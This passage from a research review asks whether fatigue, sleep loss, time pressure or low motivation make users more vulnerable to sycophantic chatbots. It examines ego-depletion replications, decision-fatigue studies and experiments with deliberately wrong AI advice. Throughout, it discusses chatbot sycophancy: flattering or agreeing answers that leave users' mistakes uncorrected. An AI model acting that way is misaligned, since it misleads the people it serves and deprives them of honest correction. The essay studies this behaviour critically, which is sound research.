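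These objections are reasonable, but they came after experts had chosen the tasks. Lurquin and Miyake (2017), in *Challenges to Ego-Depletion Research Go beyond the Replication Crisis*, had already warned that such disputes would continue as long as researchers had no agreed way to tell which tasks require self-control. Multiplying three-digit numbers, for example, served as the depleting task in one study and as the easy task in Burkley's. Lurquin and Miyake also criticise a later version of the strength model, in which people can decide whether to spend or save their remaining self-control, because it can explain any result unless it specifies when people will do each.

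The two sides still disagree. In a 2024 review, Baumeister and three colleagues maintained that research had established that depletion replicates, and emphasised longer and more demanding first tasks. Inzlicht published experiments supporting depletion in the 2000s but later became one of its best-known critics. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Ego Depletion*, Inzlicht and Friese acknowledge more than 600 apparently supportive studies but call depletion "one of the chief victims of the replication crisis".

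### What this means for sycophancy

To see how much the size of the effect matters, suppose half of rested users accept a chatbot's sycophantic answer. If willingness to accept such answers follows a bell curve, and depletion raises average willingness by *d* standard deviations, the share of depleted users who accept is Φ(*d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Source of the estimate | *d* | Depleted users who accept |
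|---|---|---|
| 2010 meta-analysis | 0.62 | 73% |
| Later meta-analysis, corrected for bias | 0.24 | 59% |
| Dang and colleagues' 12 laboratories | 0.10 | 54% |
| Vohs and colleagues, upper end of the interval | 0.14 | 56% |
| Vohs and colleagues, main estimate | 0.06 | 52% |
| 23-laboratory replication | 0.04 | 52% |

If the original estimate were right, depletion would be a serious risk for anyone who uses a chatbot after a trying day. Based on the large replications, it would lead only two to four more users in every hundred, or perhaps six at most, to accept the chatbot's answer. The extra harm from sycophancy could be smaller still, because depleted users might also accept more answers from a candid adviser.

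The experiments on depletion and persuasion are therefore weak evidence for the claim about tired users. Itzchakov and colleagues found differences in opinion of 0.45 and 0.49 standard deviations in two of their experiments. If the true effect were 0.06 standard deviations, an experiment with 98 people would have about a 6% chance of finding a significant difference, compared with 5% if there were no effect. Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance. Either depletion affects persuasion far more than it affects the tasks in the replications, or the published experiments exaggerate its effect.

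None of the large replications measured persuasion, so the first possibility remains open. Researchers could test it with data from Many Labs 3, in which the same people did the Stroop task and read strong or weak arguments for a compulsory exam. They could check whether weak arguments were more convincing to those who had done the Stroop task first, though this would not test sycophancy.

If depletion is tiny or absent, there is no good reason to expect that resisting cake or concentrating for ten minutes makes users noticeably more susceptible to flattery, or to design chatbots around a store of willpower that each decision drains. Wan and colleagues' finding about certainty also becomes doubtful, although people could still mistake feeling tired for a sign that they had read carefully, even if no resource had run low.

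The experiments on distraction, mental load, time limits and personal relevance do not depend on depletion. They do not require the assumption that self-control is a resource or that the effects of one task carry over to the next.

The replications also provide little evidence about people who are really exhausted. A few minutes of awkward writing can't show how a nurse's judgement changes by the end of a night shift. In Vohs and colleagues' project, the depleted group rated their fatigue at 3.29 on a seven-point scale, and the other group rated theirs at 2.89. An exploratory analysis suggested a larger depletion effect among people who reported more fatigue, though they may have differed in other ways.

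## Sleep loss, long work and late hours

Mental fatigue is tiredness and reduced performance after long mental work or lost sleep, whatever theory explains it. Ego depletion researchers try to tire people in a few minutes, but mental fatigue researchers study much more demanding conditions, such as a night without sleep or most of a shift answering phone calls.

*Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, describes a meta-analysis in which sleep loss impaired simple tasks, such as watching for a signal, considerably more than complex ones. The impairment was about three times as great when people worked during the body's natural night. Sleep loss can still impair complex thinking, though. In *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, Ferguson describes a Washington State University experiment that suggests people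 who haven't slept find it harder to adapt their decisions to unexpected events.

Checking a chatbot's answers partly resembles both kinds of task. Most answers are acceptable and nothing marks the ones that aren't, so users have to stay alert. When they notice a problem, they have to reconsider a plan they may already like.

### Suggestibility and false confessions

Psychologists use the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale to measure how readily people give in to leading questions about a story they have heard. In *Effects of sleep loss on confidence-accuracy relationships for reasoning and eyewitness memory*, Blagrove and Akehurst (2000) compared 48 people who had been awake for 29 to 50 hours with 45 who had slept. The sleepless group was more suggestible but remained confident in the answers the questions had suggested. But they underestimated how well they had done on reasoning tests. A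 tired user might likewise doubt their own reasoning while feeling sure of an answer the chatbot had suggested.

Less extreme sleep loss can have a similar effect. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016) tested 58 young adults after one night without sleep. They also tested young adults and 54 adolescents after a week with five hours in bed each night. Those short of sleep were more likely to add misleading information to their memories of an event.

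In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016) repeatedly warned 88 students never to press the Escape key, because doing so could destroy the study's data. About a week after the first session, half the students slept in the laboratory and half stayed up all night. In the morning, the researchers asked everyone to read and sign a statement falsely saying that they had pressed the key in the first session. They showed it a second time to anyone who refused.

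| Students | Signed at first request | Signed at second request after refusing | Signed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 8 of 44 (18%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 17 of 44 (39%) |
| Sleepless | 22 of 44 (50%) | 8 of 22 (36%) | 30 of 44 (68%) |

Nearly all of the difference between the groups arose at the first request. Sleep loss also had a larger effect on students who had given quick, wrong answers to logic puzzles in the first session, though the estimate of this interaction is very imprecise. Students who signed were in much the same mood as those who refused, so mood probably doesn't explain the result. Failure to read the statement doesn't explain it either, since only two students failed a comprehension check and leaving them out changed nothing.

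This is good evidence that a night without sleep makes people more willing to accept a false statement, but the experiment had no equivalent of a candid adviser. Frenda and colleagues point out that they did not test true confessions. If sleep loss also makes people more willing to sign true statements, it may make them more willing to accept a chatbot's corrections. A candid chatbot would then help them more than it helps rested users, and replacing it with a sycophantic one would deprive them of those corrections as well as expose them to flattery.

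The pressures also differ. Saul Kassin, who helped devise the procedure that Frenda and colleagues adapted, told Smithsonian magazine that exhausted people are more suggestible and more willing to do whatever will end an unpleasant situation. A chatbot user can end the conversation by closing the window, which suggests that sleep loss would affect chatbot users less than it affected the students. But a sycophantic answer is one the user would like to believe, while a false confession goes against a person's interests, which suggests that the effect could be larger.

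Tired people may also give an adviser less information. Medical Xpress' *Experiment contradicts assumptions about sleep loss and criminal interrogations* (2020) reports that people with mildly restricted sleep disclosed about 7% less information when first interviewed and felt less motivated to remember. A chatbot given fewer details about a quarrel will probably give worse advice whether or not it is sycophantic. The drop in motivation also shows how hard it is to study fatigue separately from low motivation.

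### Decision fatigue in court and on the telephone

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

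Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges choose the easiest option, which is to leave things as they are. Refusals seemed to take less work. They averaged 5.2 minutes, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

This interpretation requires the order of cases to be effectively random. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was, because the order usually depended on when prisoners' lawyers arrived and because the judges knew nothing about the next case when they chose to take a break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and disagreed. They reported that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they accounted for legal representation.

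Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that the pattern could appear even if judges never tired. He simulated a judge who decides every case on its merits but won't start one that seems likely to run past the break. With five minutes left, 12% of favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all rulings were favourable, the expected share among the cases that fit is

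(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

or 13%. The judge's first case after the break is often a long one that didn't fit before it, so the share of favourable rulings jumps again.

The simulated judge has to estimate how long the next case will take, which real judges may not have been able to do. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the simulation still produced a decline, but only of about 15%. Part of that decline arose because he followed Danziger and colleagues in leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session. His simulations suggest that the real effect of fatigue was much smaller than the famous figures imply, though they don't rule out an effect.

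Studies of other professions have found similar patterns. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes earlier studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics and opioids later in the day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts were less accurate when they issued many forecasts in one day. But fatigue may not explain these patterns, because patients seen later in the day may differ from those seen earlier, and analysts may issue more forecasts on unusually eventful days.

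Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided this problem. They had data on 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses at a Swedish medical advice line, and they fixed their hypotheses and methods before seeing the data. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift (at work for 6.5 hours on average) and nurses starting an afternoon shift (0.6 hours) took calls from the same queue. If decision fatigue is real, the nurses finishing their shift should have relied more on their usual rating for each type of complaint and, as a precaution, rated cases as more urgent.

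The differences were tiny. The morning nurses had 1.07 times the odds of giving the usual rating (95% interval 0.94 to 1.20), and their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher (interval −0.002 to 0.102). Differences between calls just before and just after breaks were also small, but in the opposite direction.

Andersson and colleagues calculated that the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. This figure overstates the evidence against a small effect because their calculation assumed in advance that enormous effects were plausible. It gave about a one-in-three chance to differences of more than 10 points on an urgency scale that runs only from 0 to 4. Under that assumption, almost any small difference counts as evidence for no effect. The intervals are a better guide, and they rule out a moderate effect on urgency ratings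 but not one of 0.05 or even 0.10.

The study also shows that time of day can be a misleading sign of fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the calls themselves probably differed, for example because local clinics were closed, so the increase may not reflect decision fatigue. They did not ask the nurses how tired they felt, and the nurses had software to guide their assessments. The results therefore apply more to an ordinary working day in a structured job than to someone who has been awake all night.

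### Tired people and automated advice

Medical researchers often assume that tiredness makes people rely too much on computers, but experiments with tired operators give this assumption little support. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, for example, states that people using imperfect decision-support systems are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable and they are doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* lists fatigue among the things that make overreliance worse.

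In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept 36 military personnel awake for about 24 hours. The participants searched sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects while software circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly. They accepted 26.8% of the wrong suggestions when alert, 21.2% after midnight and 23.1% the next morning. Neither this rate nor the share of correct suggestions they rejected changed reliably.

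Their confidence did become a poorer guide to their accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 means that confidence is unrelated to accuracy and 1 means that it perfectly separates correct decisions from incorrect ones, they scored 0.75 when alert and 0.70 the next morning. They had become more confident in their false alarms. A tired user might therefore accept no more bad answers than usual but be less able to tell which decisions to revisit.

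All the sessions with tired participants came last, so practice could have hidden some of the harm. Participants took an average of 103 minutes to finish the task with the software when alert and 73 minutes the next morning. The drop may reflect practice, haste or both.

Clegg and colleagues compared people working at 5 a.m. with people working at 5 p.m. In one task, 49 people ran a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. The early-morning group checked the system more often than the afternoon group. They also took more steps to verify the software's first wrong diagnosis than they had taken for a correct one, while the afternoon group did not. An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues also found that tired operators compensated by looking at more information.

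The extra checking did not help much. At the first wrong diagnosis, only 17% of repairs were correct on average, with no significant difference between the groups. In a separate multitasking test, people noticed 85% of red warning lights in the afternoon but only 64% in the early morning, and the drop appeared only when the other work was difficult. Tired people seem able to keep up their performance on what they regard as their main task at the expense of the others.

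Chatbot users may have less reason to compensate for tiredness. Clegg and colleagues warned participants that the software could fail and told them to verify its diagnoses, and an alarm went off at every fault. Someone who asks a chatbot about a resignation letter at midnight gets no alarm and may not see checking the answer as part of the task.

People can rely far too much on automated advice even when they aren't especially tired. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment did not compare tired and rested readers, but when overreliance is already this common, fatigue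 can't increase it as much.

None of these experiments measured sycophancy. The software made mistakes regardless of what the operator believed, whereas a sycophantic chatbot's mistakes tend to match the user's opinion. A tired operator may notice a wrong diagnosis by checking it against a gauge, but a tired user who checks a chatbot's praise against their own view of their plan will find no conflict.

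### Chatbots at three in the morning

Two analyses of real chatbot conversations describe what people talked about at different times of day, but not how tired they were or whether the assistant flattered them. *It's About Time* (2025) analyses 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot. People mostly used it to get things done when they were at work on their computers, but turned to philosophy, health and wellness on their phones at night. Microsoft AI's summary of the findings, also titled *It's About Time*, adds that religion and philosophy rank higher among topics in the early hours. Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, a later analysis of more than half a million health conversations, also found that topics changed over the day.

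If users ask about different topics at night, that alone can look like an effect of fatigue. Suppose, with invented figures, that users accept 60% of sycophantic answers to personal questions and 20% of those to factual ones, at any hour. If a fifth of daytime questions are personal, users accept 28% of sycophantic answers during the day. If three fifths of night-time questions are personal, they accept 44% at night. The 16-point rise is due entirely to the change in topics.

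Comparing only conversations on the same topic would help, but people who ask about a breakup at 3 a.m. may still differ from those who ask at 3 p.m. They may be lonelier and more distressed, and may have nobody awake to offer a second opinion. Distress can change the chatbot's answers as well as how carefully users check them. Time of day is also a poor measure of fatigue, since a night-shift worker who slept until the evening may be wide awake at 3 a.m.

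Long chatbot sessions may themselves tire people. *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026) analyses 1,054 responses about using AI for study. Some people said that long sessions left them physically drained or that they had to reread answers repeatedly. Others described asking AI before they had tried to think. These are self-reports with no comparison group, but they suggest that if tired users do check answers less, heavy reliance on AI could be a cause of both the tiredness and the reduced checking.

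Users also choose when to stop, and those who find a chatbot's praise unconvincing may leave sooner than those who enjoy it. The people still talking at the end of a long session would then be more accepting on average, even if nobody had become more tired or trusting. Glöckner found a similar problem in the parole data, where the cases at the end of a session were not a fair sample of all cases. The chatbot's answers may also change as a conversation grows longer, and users' beliefs can escalate along with them, so researchers can't use session length as a measure of fatigue.

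## Time pressure and low motivation when AI advice is wrong

Time pressure and low motivation are easier to study than exhaustion because researchers can set a deadline or pay people for correct answers. Several researchers have done so while an AI gave wrong advice, and measured overreliance, or following that advice. They did not vary sycophancy, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether it does more harm to rushed or unmotivated users. Some of the experiments come closer to sycophancy than others because the wrong advice matched what the user already thought.

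### A chatbot with a hidden switch

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind almost at once. In a question of this type, a notebook and a pen might cost £2.20 together, with the notebook costing £2 more than the pen. Many people would say that the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p.

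Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot based on GPT-4o that appeared with each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The study randomized which answer it gave on each question, so any difference in accuracy between questions where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong can be attributed to the advice.

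In Study 1, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8% of the questions right. Another 238 people with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, although they consulted it on only about half of the questions. When they did consult it, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

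Some of the people who followed wrong advice would have made the tempting mistake anyway, so the 79.8% overstates the damage. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure.

### Thirty seconds per question

Study 2 tested time pressure. All 485 participants could use the chatbot on every question except one. Of these participants, 228 had a 30-second timer on each question, and the rest had no time limit. Shaw and Nave expected the limit to make people rely more on the chatbot.

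The time limit hardly changed how often people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). They followed correct advice less often under the limit (67.4% against 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time before they could enter an answer. The effect of the limit did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice.

The time limit did make people less accurate. The table covers frequent users, defined as those who consulted the chatbot at least twice, but the figures for working alone come from all participants.

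| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Loss from wrong advice, compared with working alone | 26.5 points | 20.5 points |
| Loss from wrong advice, compared with right advice | 59.6 points | 59.2 points |

Hurried users given wrong advice did worst of all, getting only about one question in eight right. But they would also have done badly alone, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy no more than it did for people with unlimited time. The claim about hurried users would hold here only if there were an interaction, with a larger loss in the right-hand column. The loss there is six points smaller compared with working alone, and almost identical compared with getting right advice. The second comparison is closer to the one between a sycophantic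 AI and a candid adviser, although no real adviser is always right.

Hurried people had less accuracy to lose, which could hide a greater vulnerability to wrong advice. But Shaw and Nave also report odds ratios, which are less affected by this problem, and these were nearly the same at 0.25 without the time limit and 0.28 with it. The estimates are not very precise, because each person answered only one question without AI, and the standard errors for those two figures are 3.1 points each. Hurried users could still have lost slightly more accuracy.

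The frequent users were also self-selected. They trusted AI more than the other participants did and had a lower need for cognition. Without the chatbot, they might have scored differently from the average participant, and the time limit may have changed who consulted it. An analysis that pools all three studies avoids this problem by including people who rarely used the chatbot. In that analysis, time pressure reduced accuracy by 13.5 points both when people worked alone and when the available advice was right, and by 11.3 points when the advice was wrong. If time pressure made wrong advice more harmful, accuracy should have fallen most when the advice was wrong.

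Shaw and Nave nevertheless write that time pressure "increased cognitive surrender", with an odds ratio of 3.19. This ratio compares people who followed wrong advice with people who rejected it and then answered correctly, leaving out those who rejected it and still got the question wrong. It therefore doesn't mean that hurried people were much more likely to follow wrong advice.

Under the time limit, the share of people who rejected the chatbot's wrong advice and found the right answer fell by about 12 percentage points to 6.2%. The share who rejected the advice but still answered incorrectly rose by about 8 points to 13.8%, which accounts for most of that drop. By subtraction, the share who followed the advice rose only from about 76% to 80%, but the ratio of people who followed it to people who rejected it and answered correctly rose from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1.

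### Advice on the screen from the start

A different experiment did find that time pressure increased overreliance. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation.

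In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown from the start was 51% without time pressure and 56% with it, not a significant difference. But after working with a timer, people kept up their fast pace in blocks without one, so the blocks without timers were not a good comparison.

The second experiment therefore assigned 316 people to work either with or without timers throughout. The timers suggested 60 seconds per puzzle but did not enforce it.

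| When the AI's advice appeared | Overreliance without time pressure | Overreliance with time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% |
| After the user's own answer | 36% | 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% was significant. Under time pressure, overreliance was also significantly higher when the advice came with the puzzle than when it came after the user's own answer.

Two differences between the experiments could explain why Shaw and Nave found no such rise. Their participants had to open a chat and ask for help, which used up some of the 30 seconds, whereas the alien puzzles came with a recommendation that people could accept at once. Even without a time limit, Shaw and Nave's participants also followed wrong advice about three quarters of the time, which left less room for an increase.

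The rise may also overstate the harm. Swaroop and colleagues counted overreliance whenever a person gave the same answer as a mistaken AI, including when the AI recommended an acceptable but inferior medicine. Hurried people may choose that medicine more often even without advice. To measure the harm from bad advice, the researchers would have to subtract the mistakes people make on the same puzzles without advice.

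An earlier study by Cao and colleagues, summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on when it occurs. People did not consistently rely more on the AI when they had less time to form their first opinion, and they usually relied on it less when they had less time to reconsider after seeing its advice. People on a short deadline may keep their first answer because changing it takes time. In that case, time pressure would protect them from bad advice that contradicts their first answer, but not from bad advice that agrees with it.

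People in a hurry can also gain more from good advice. In the second alien experiment, time pressure reduced the average score from 0.66 to 0.51 among people with no AI, but only from 0.77 to 0.74 among those who saw the AI's advice from the start. The AI therefore raised the average score by 0.11 without time pressure and by 0.23 with it, even though its recommendations were often flawed.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) found a similar pattern in a longer task. The researchers asked 393 people to act as city council members and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to clean up polluted water. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot that answered questions about the documents, and the researchers never saw it misrepresent the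 documents in testing.

With only 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot for the first third of the time averaged 3.80 on their essays, compared with 2.75 for people who never had it. With 30 minutes, those who had it from the start tended to do worse than those who began alone, and remembered less of what the documents said than those who never had it.

The experiment did not include wrong advice, but it is relevant to comparing a sycophantic adviser with a candid one. If hurried users benefit most from an accurate assistant, they also lose most when a sycophantic one replaces it, even if they are no more gullible than anyone else. This applies only to the extent that sycophancy removes the useful part of the answer. A chatbot that praises an essay but still lists its errors would do hurried users much less harm.

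Mental load is different from time pressure. Lee's experiment with a flattering computer and a second task comes closer to testing the claim than any of these experiments with deadlines. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) asked participants how mentally demanding they found an AI's advice, which measures the effort of using the advice rather than the effect of something else competing for the user's attention.

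### Paying people to be right

In their third study, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They gave 238 of the 450 participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they had got it right. The others received no bonus or feedback.

The bonus and feedback together raised people's rejection of wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2%, up from 87.6%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than more suspicious of all advice. They still followed wrong advice more than half of the time.

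The study can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible. The money gave people a reason to check the chatbot's answers, but they also learned from the feedback that it made mistakes. Someone who has just lost 20 cents by trusting it may check its next answer even if they care no more about the task than before.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedback can have a large effect on how much people rely on an assistant. In four experiments, people answered questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. With feedback, people relied 67% of the time on an assistant that had always been right and 21% of the time on one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%,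 and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two assistants were equally persuasive.

Users who ask a chatbot about a quarrel or a career change rarely get such feedback. Usually nobody tells them soon afterward that they were partly to blame for the quarrel, and if the career change turns out badly months later, they may not connect it with the chatbot's advice. The improvement in Shaw and Nave's study may therefore be larger than motivation alone would produce in everyday use.

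In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that an AI was likely to get wrong, and its answers were almost always incorrect. Participants could always decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, the researchers tested the effect of money without added feedback by giving some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and taking away 10 cents for each wrong one.

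When the AI was available, the prospect of losing money made people consult it less and answer more accurately, but it did not make them much more willing to admit they didn't know an answer. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, people without incentives declined to answer 35% of the questions when they had no AI and 1% when they had it. People with incentives declined 39% and 7%, respectively.

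The table compares these experiments with Shaw and Nave's third study. It includes everyone with access to the AI, whether or not they used it. The first figure in each cell is for people without incentives and the second is for people with them. In Shaw and Nave's study, people with incentives also received feedback.

| Experiment | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with wrong advice available | Loss in points |
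|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | 42.4%, 64.2% | 30.7%, 45.5% | 11.7, 18.7 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2 | 28%, 33% | 10%, 17% | 18, 16 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | 28%, 27% | 11%, 16% | 17, 11 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4 | 27%, 27% | 7%, 14% | 20, 13 |

In the last two film experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly more among people who had no financial incentive to be right. The claim about unmotivated users predicts this interaction, although the analyses of accuracy were exploratory. In Study 4, people could not avoid seeing the AI's answer, so those with incentives must have disregarded it more often.

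Shaw and Nave's results point the other way, with a larger loss among people who had incentives and feedback. The difference of 7 points is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, a plausible reason is that people who try harder at a reasoning problem are more likely to solve it, so bad advice can deprive them of more correct answers. Effort doesn't help people remember film details such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, so motivated people could improve their results on the film questions mainly by ignoring the AI.

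Questions about people's own lives probably include some of each kind. Users who think harder may find the error in a business plan's budget, but they still can't know how the other person saw a quarrel. If the film experiments are a guide, low motivation adds most to the harm when users can't work out the answer but could recognise that the AI doesn't have it either.

The incentives were also small, so they made people care only slightly more about an online quiz. Even the comparison group had chosen to take part and was being paid. People may care much less than either group when they ask a chatbot to settle a pub argument, or much more when they ask about a lump in their neck.

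### People who rarely check

Across Shaw and Nave's three studies, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong made a bigger difference to accuracy among people who trusted AI more, and a smaller difference among people with a higher need for cognition or higher scores on a short intelligence test. The size of this difference was much more strongly related to trust than to need for cognition.

In Study 1, people with a high need for cognition did better on the questions with wrong advice, apparently mainly because they consulted the chatbot less. Those who did consult it were not reliably better than other users at rejecting its mistakes. In the pooled analysis, however, among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, those with a higher need for cognition had lower odds of following it rather than rejecting it and answering correctly.

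Study 2 found no sign that a deadline is especially harmful to people who dislike effortful thinking. Time pressure did not significantly change how either need for cognition or trust in AI related to following advice.

Other results on need for cognition are mixed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which people with a low need for cognition relied on AI too much. Swaroop and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that experiment, found no significant relationship in their own study. They suggest the alien puzzles were enjoyable enough to engage everyone. They also measured need for cognition with only four questions.

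Swaroop and colleagues found that overreliance was fairly stable within a session. They could predict who would rely on the AI too much in the second ten minutes from how people had behaved in the first ten, with or without time pressure. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Decision to Verify*, where 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half of the time. Participants could check its answers online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked and others never did. Their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, mattered more to whether they checked than the features of the answer.

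A deadline or a tiring day can't reduce checking among people who never check AI advice. Those who always check may keep doing so out of habit. Time pressure and fatigue would then matter most for people who check only when they have the time and energy. An average across all users could hide a substantial effect on that group.

Yazan and colleagues also gave some participants a warm chatbot and others a neutral one. People agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong, so a friendly manner can increase overreliance among people who are free to check the advice. But a warm tone alone is not sycophancy, and the researchers did not vary how tired, hurried or motivated people were.

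### Wrong advice that matches the user's view

The AIs in the film experiments and the alien puzzles made mistakes that did not depend on what the user believed, as did the faulty software in the experiments on tired operators. In the film experiments, many people probably had no opinion for the AI to agree with.

Shaw and Nave's chatbot comes closer to sycophancy, because its mistakes were the ones people tend to make on their own. It confirmed the answer of any participant who already thought the pen cost 20p. But it also gave this answer to participants who had worked out that the pen cost 10p, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with them.

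The same data suggest what would have happened if the chatbot had agreed with everyone's first answer. People would have kept those answers, right or wrong, so their accuracy would have been about the same as when they worked alone. Such a chatbot would do no harm compared with having no AI, but it would deprive people of the useful corrections they would get from one that gives the right answer.

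In Study 3, people without incentives and feedback got 42.4% right alone and 68.5% right when correct advice was available, so losing the corrections would lower their score by about 26 percentage points. People with incentives and feedback got 64.2% and 81.0% right, so they would lose about 17 points. Even if unmotivated users checked the chatbot's answers just as carefully, they would lose more because they would bring more mistakes for it to confirm.

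The calculation gives a different result for time pressure. In the pooled analysis, time pressure reduced accuracy by 13.5 points both when people worked alone and when the available advice was right, so the loss would be the same with or without a deadline. The calculation also assumes that agreement leaves people where they started, but agreement could make them more confident or stop them from reconsidering an answer they would otherwise have corrected.

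Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) examined how people respond when an AI happens to share their mistake. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from an AI that was often inaccurate. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second timer. These images began to blur before the time ran out, but the experts could still enter an estimate afterwards.

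Rosbach and colleagues measured how far the experts moved towards the AI with the formula

reliance = |*F* − *B*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *B*|)

where *B* is the expert's own earlier estimate, *A* is the AI's estimate and *F* is the final one. An expert who first said 40%, saw the AI say 60% and settled on 50% would score 0.5. Average reliance was 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it. The difference is small but statistically significant.

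The researchers then looked at cases where the expert and the AI had both erred in the same direction. The closer the AI's estimate was to the expert's earlier one, the closer the expert's final estimate was to the AI's. They call this confirmation bias. Under time pressure, the slope of the relationship fell from 0.65 to 0.56. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen the bias, but concluded that it seemed to weaken it.

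That conclusion is doubtful. Suppose that an expert always gives the AI's estimate the same weight *w*, whether or not it agrees with their own. Then

distance of final estimate from AI = (1 − *w*) × distance of earlier estimate from AI

and the slope is 1 − *w*. A weight of 0.35 without the timer and 0.44 with it would produce exactly the slopes that Rosbach and colleagues found, with no confirmation bias in either case. The fall in the slope may therefore be another sign that hurried experts relied more on the AI in general. The researchers also did not report a test of whether the two slopes differed by more than chance.

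They recognised that the overall relationship could appear even if experts always gave the AI's estimate the same weight, so they ran a second analysis to rule out this explanation. In it, experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 when it was close to their own earlier estimate and 0.43 when it was further away. This is better evidence that experts favour advice that confirms their mistakes, but the analysis combines the images with and without the timer, so it can't show whether time pressure changes that preference.

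The AI in this experiment was not sycophantic, since it had no information about what the experts thought. The experts had also given their own estimates two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. A chatbot user usually states an opinion moments before the chatbot agrees with it, which could make the agreement seem more convincing or more suspicious.

In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, flattery was the adviser strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, and people with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best. But the researchers did not control which advisers used flattery, so it may have been more common in conversations that were already going well. They also did not vary time pressure.

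## Why careful thinking does not always protect

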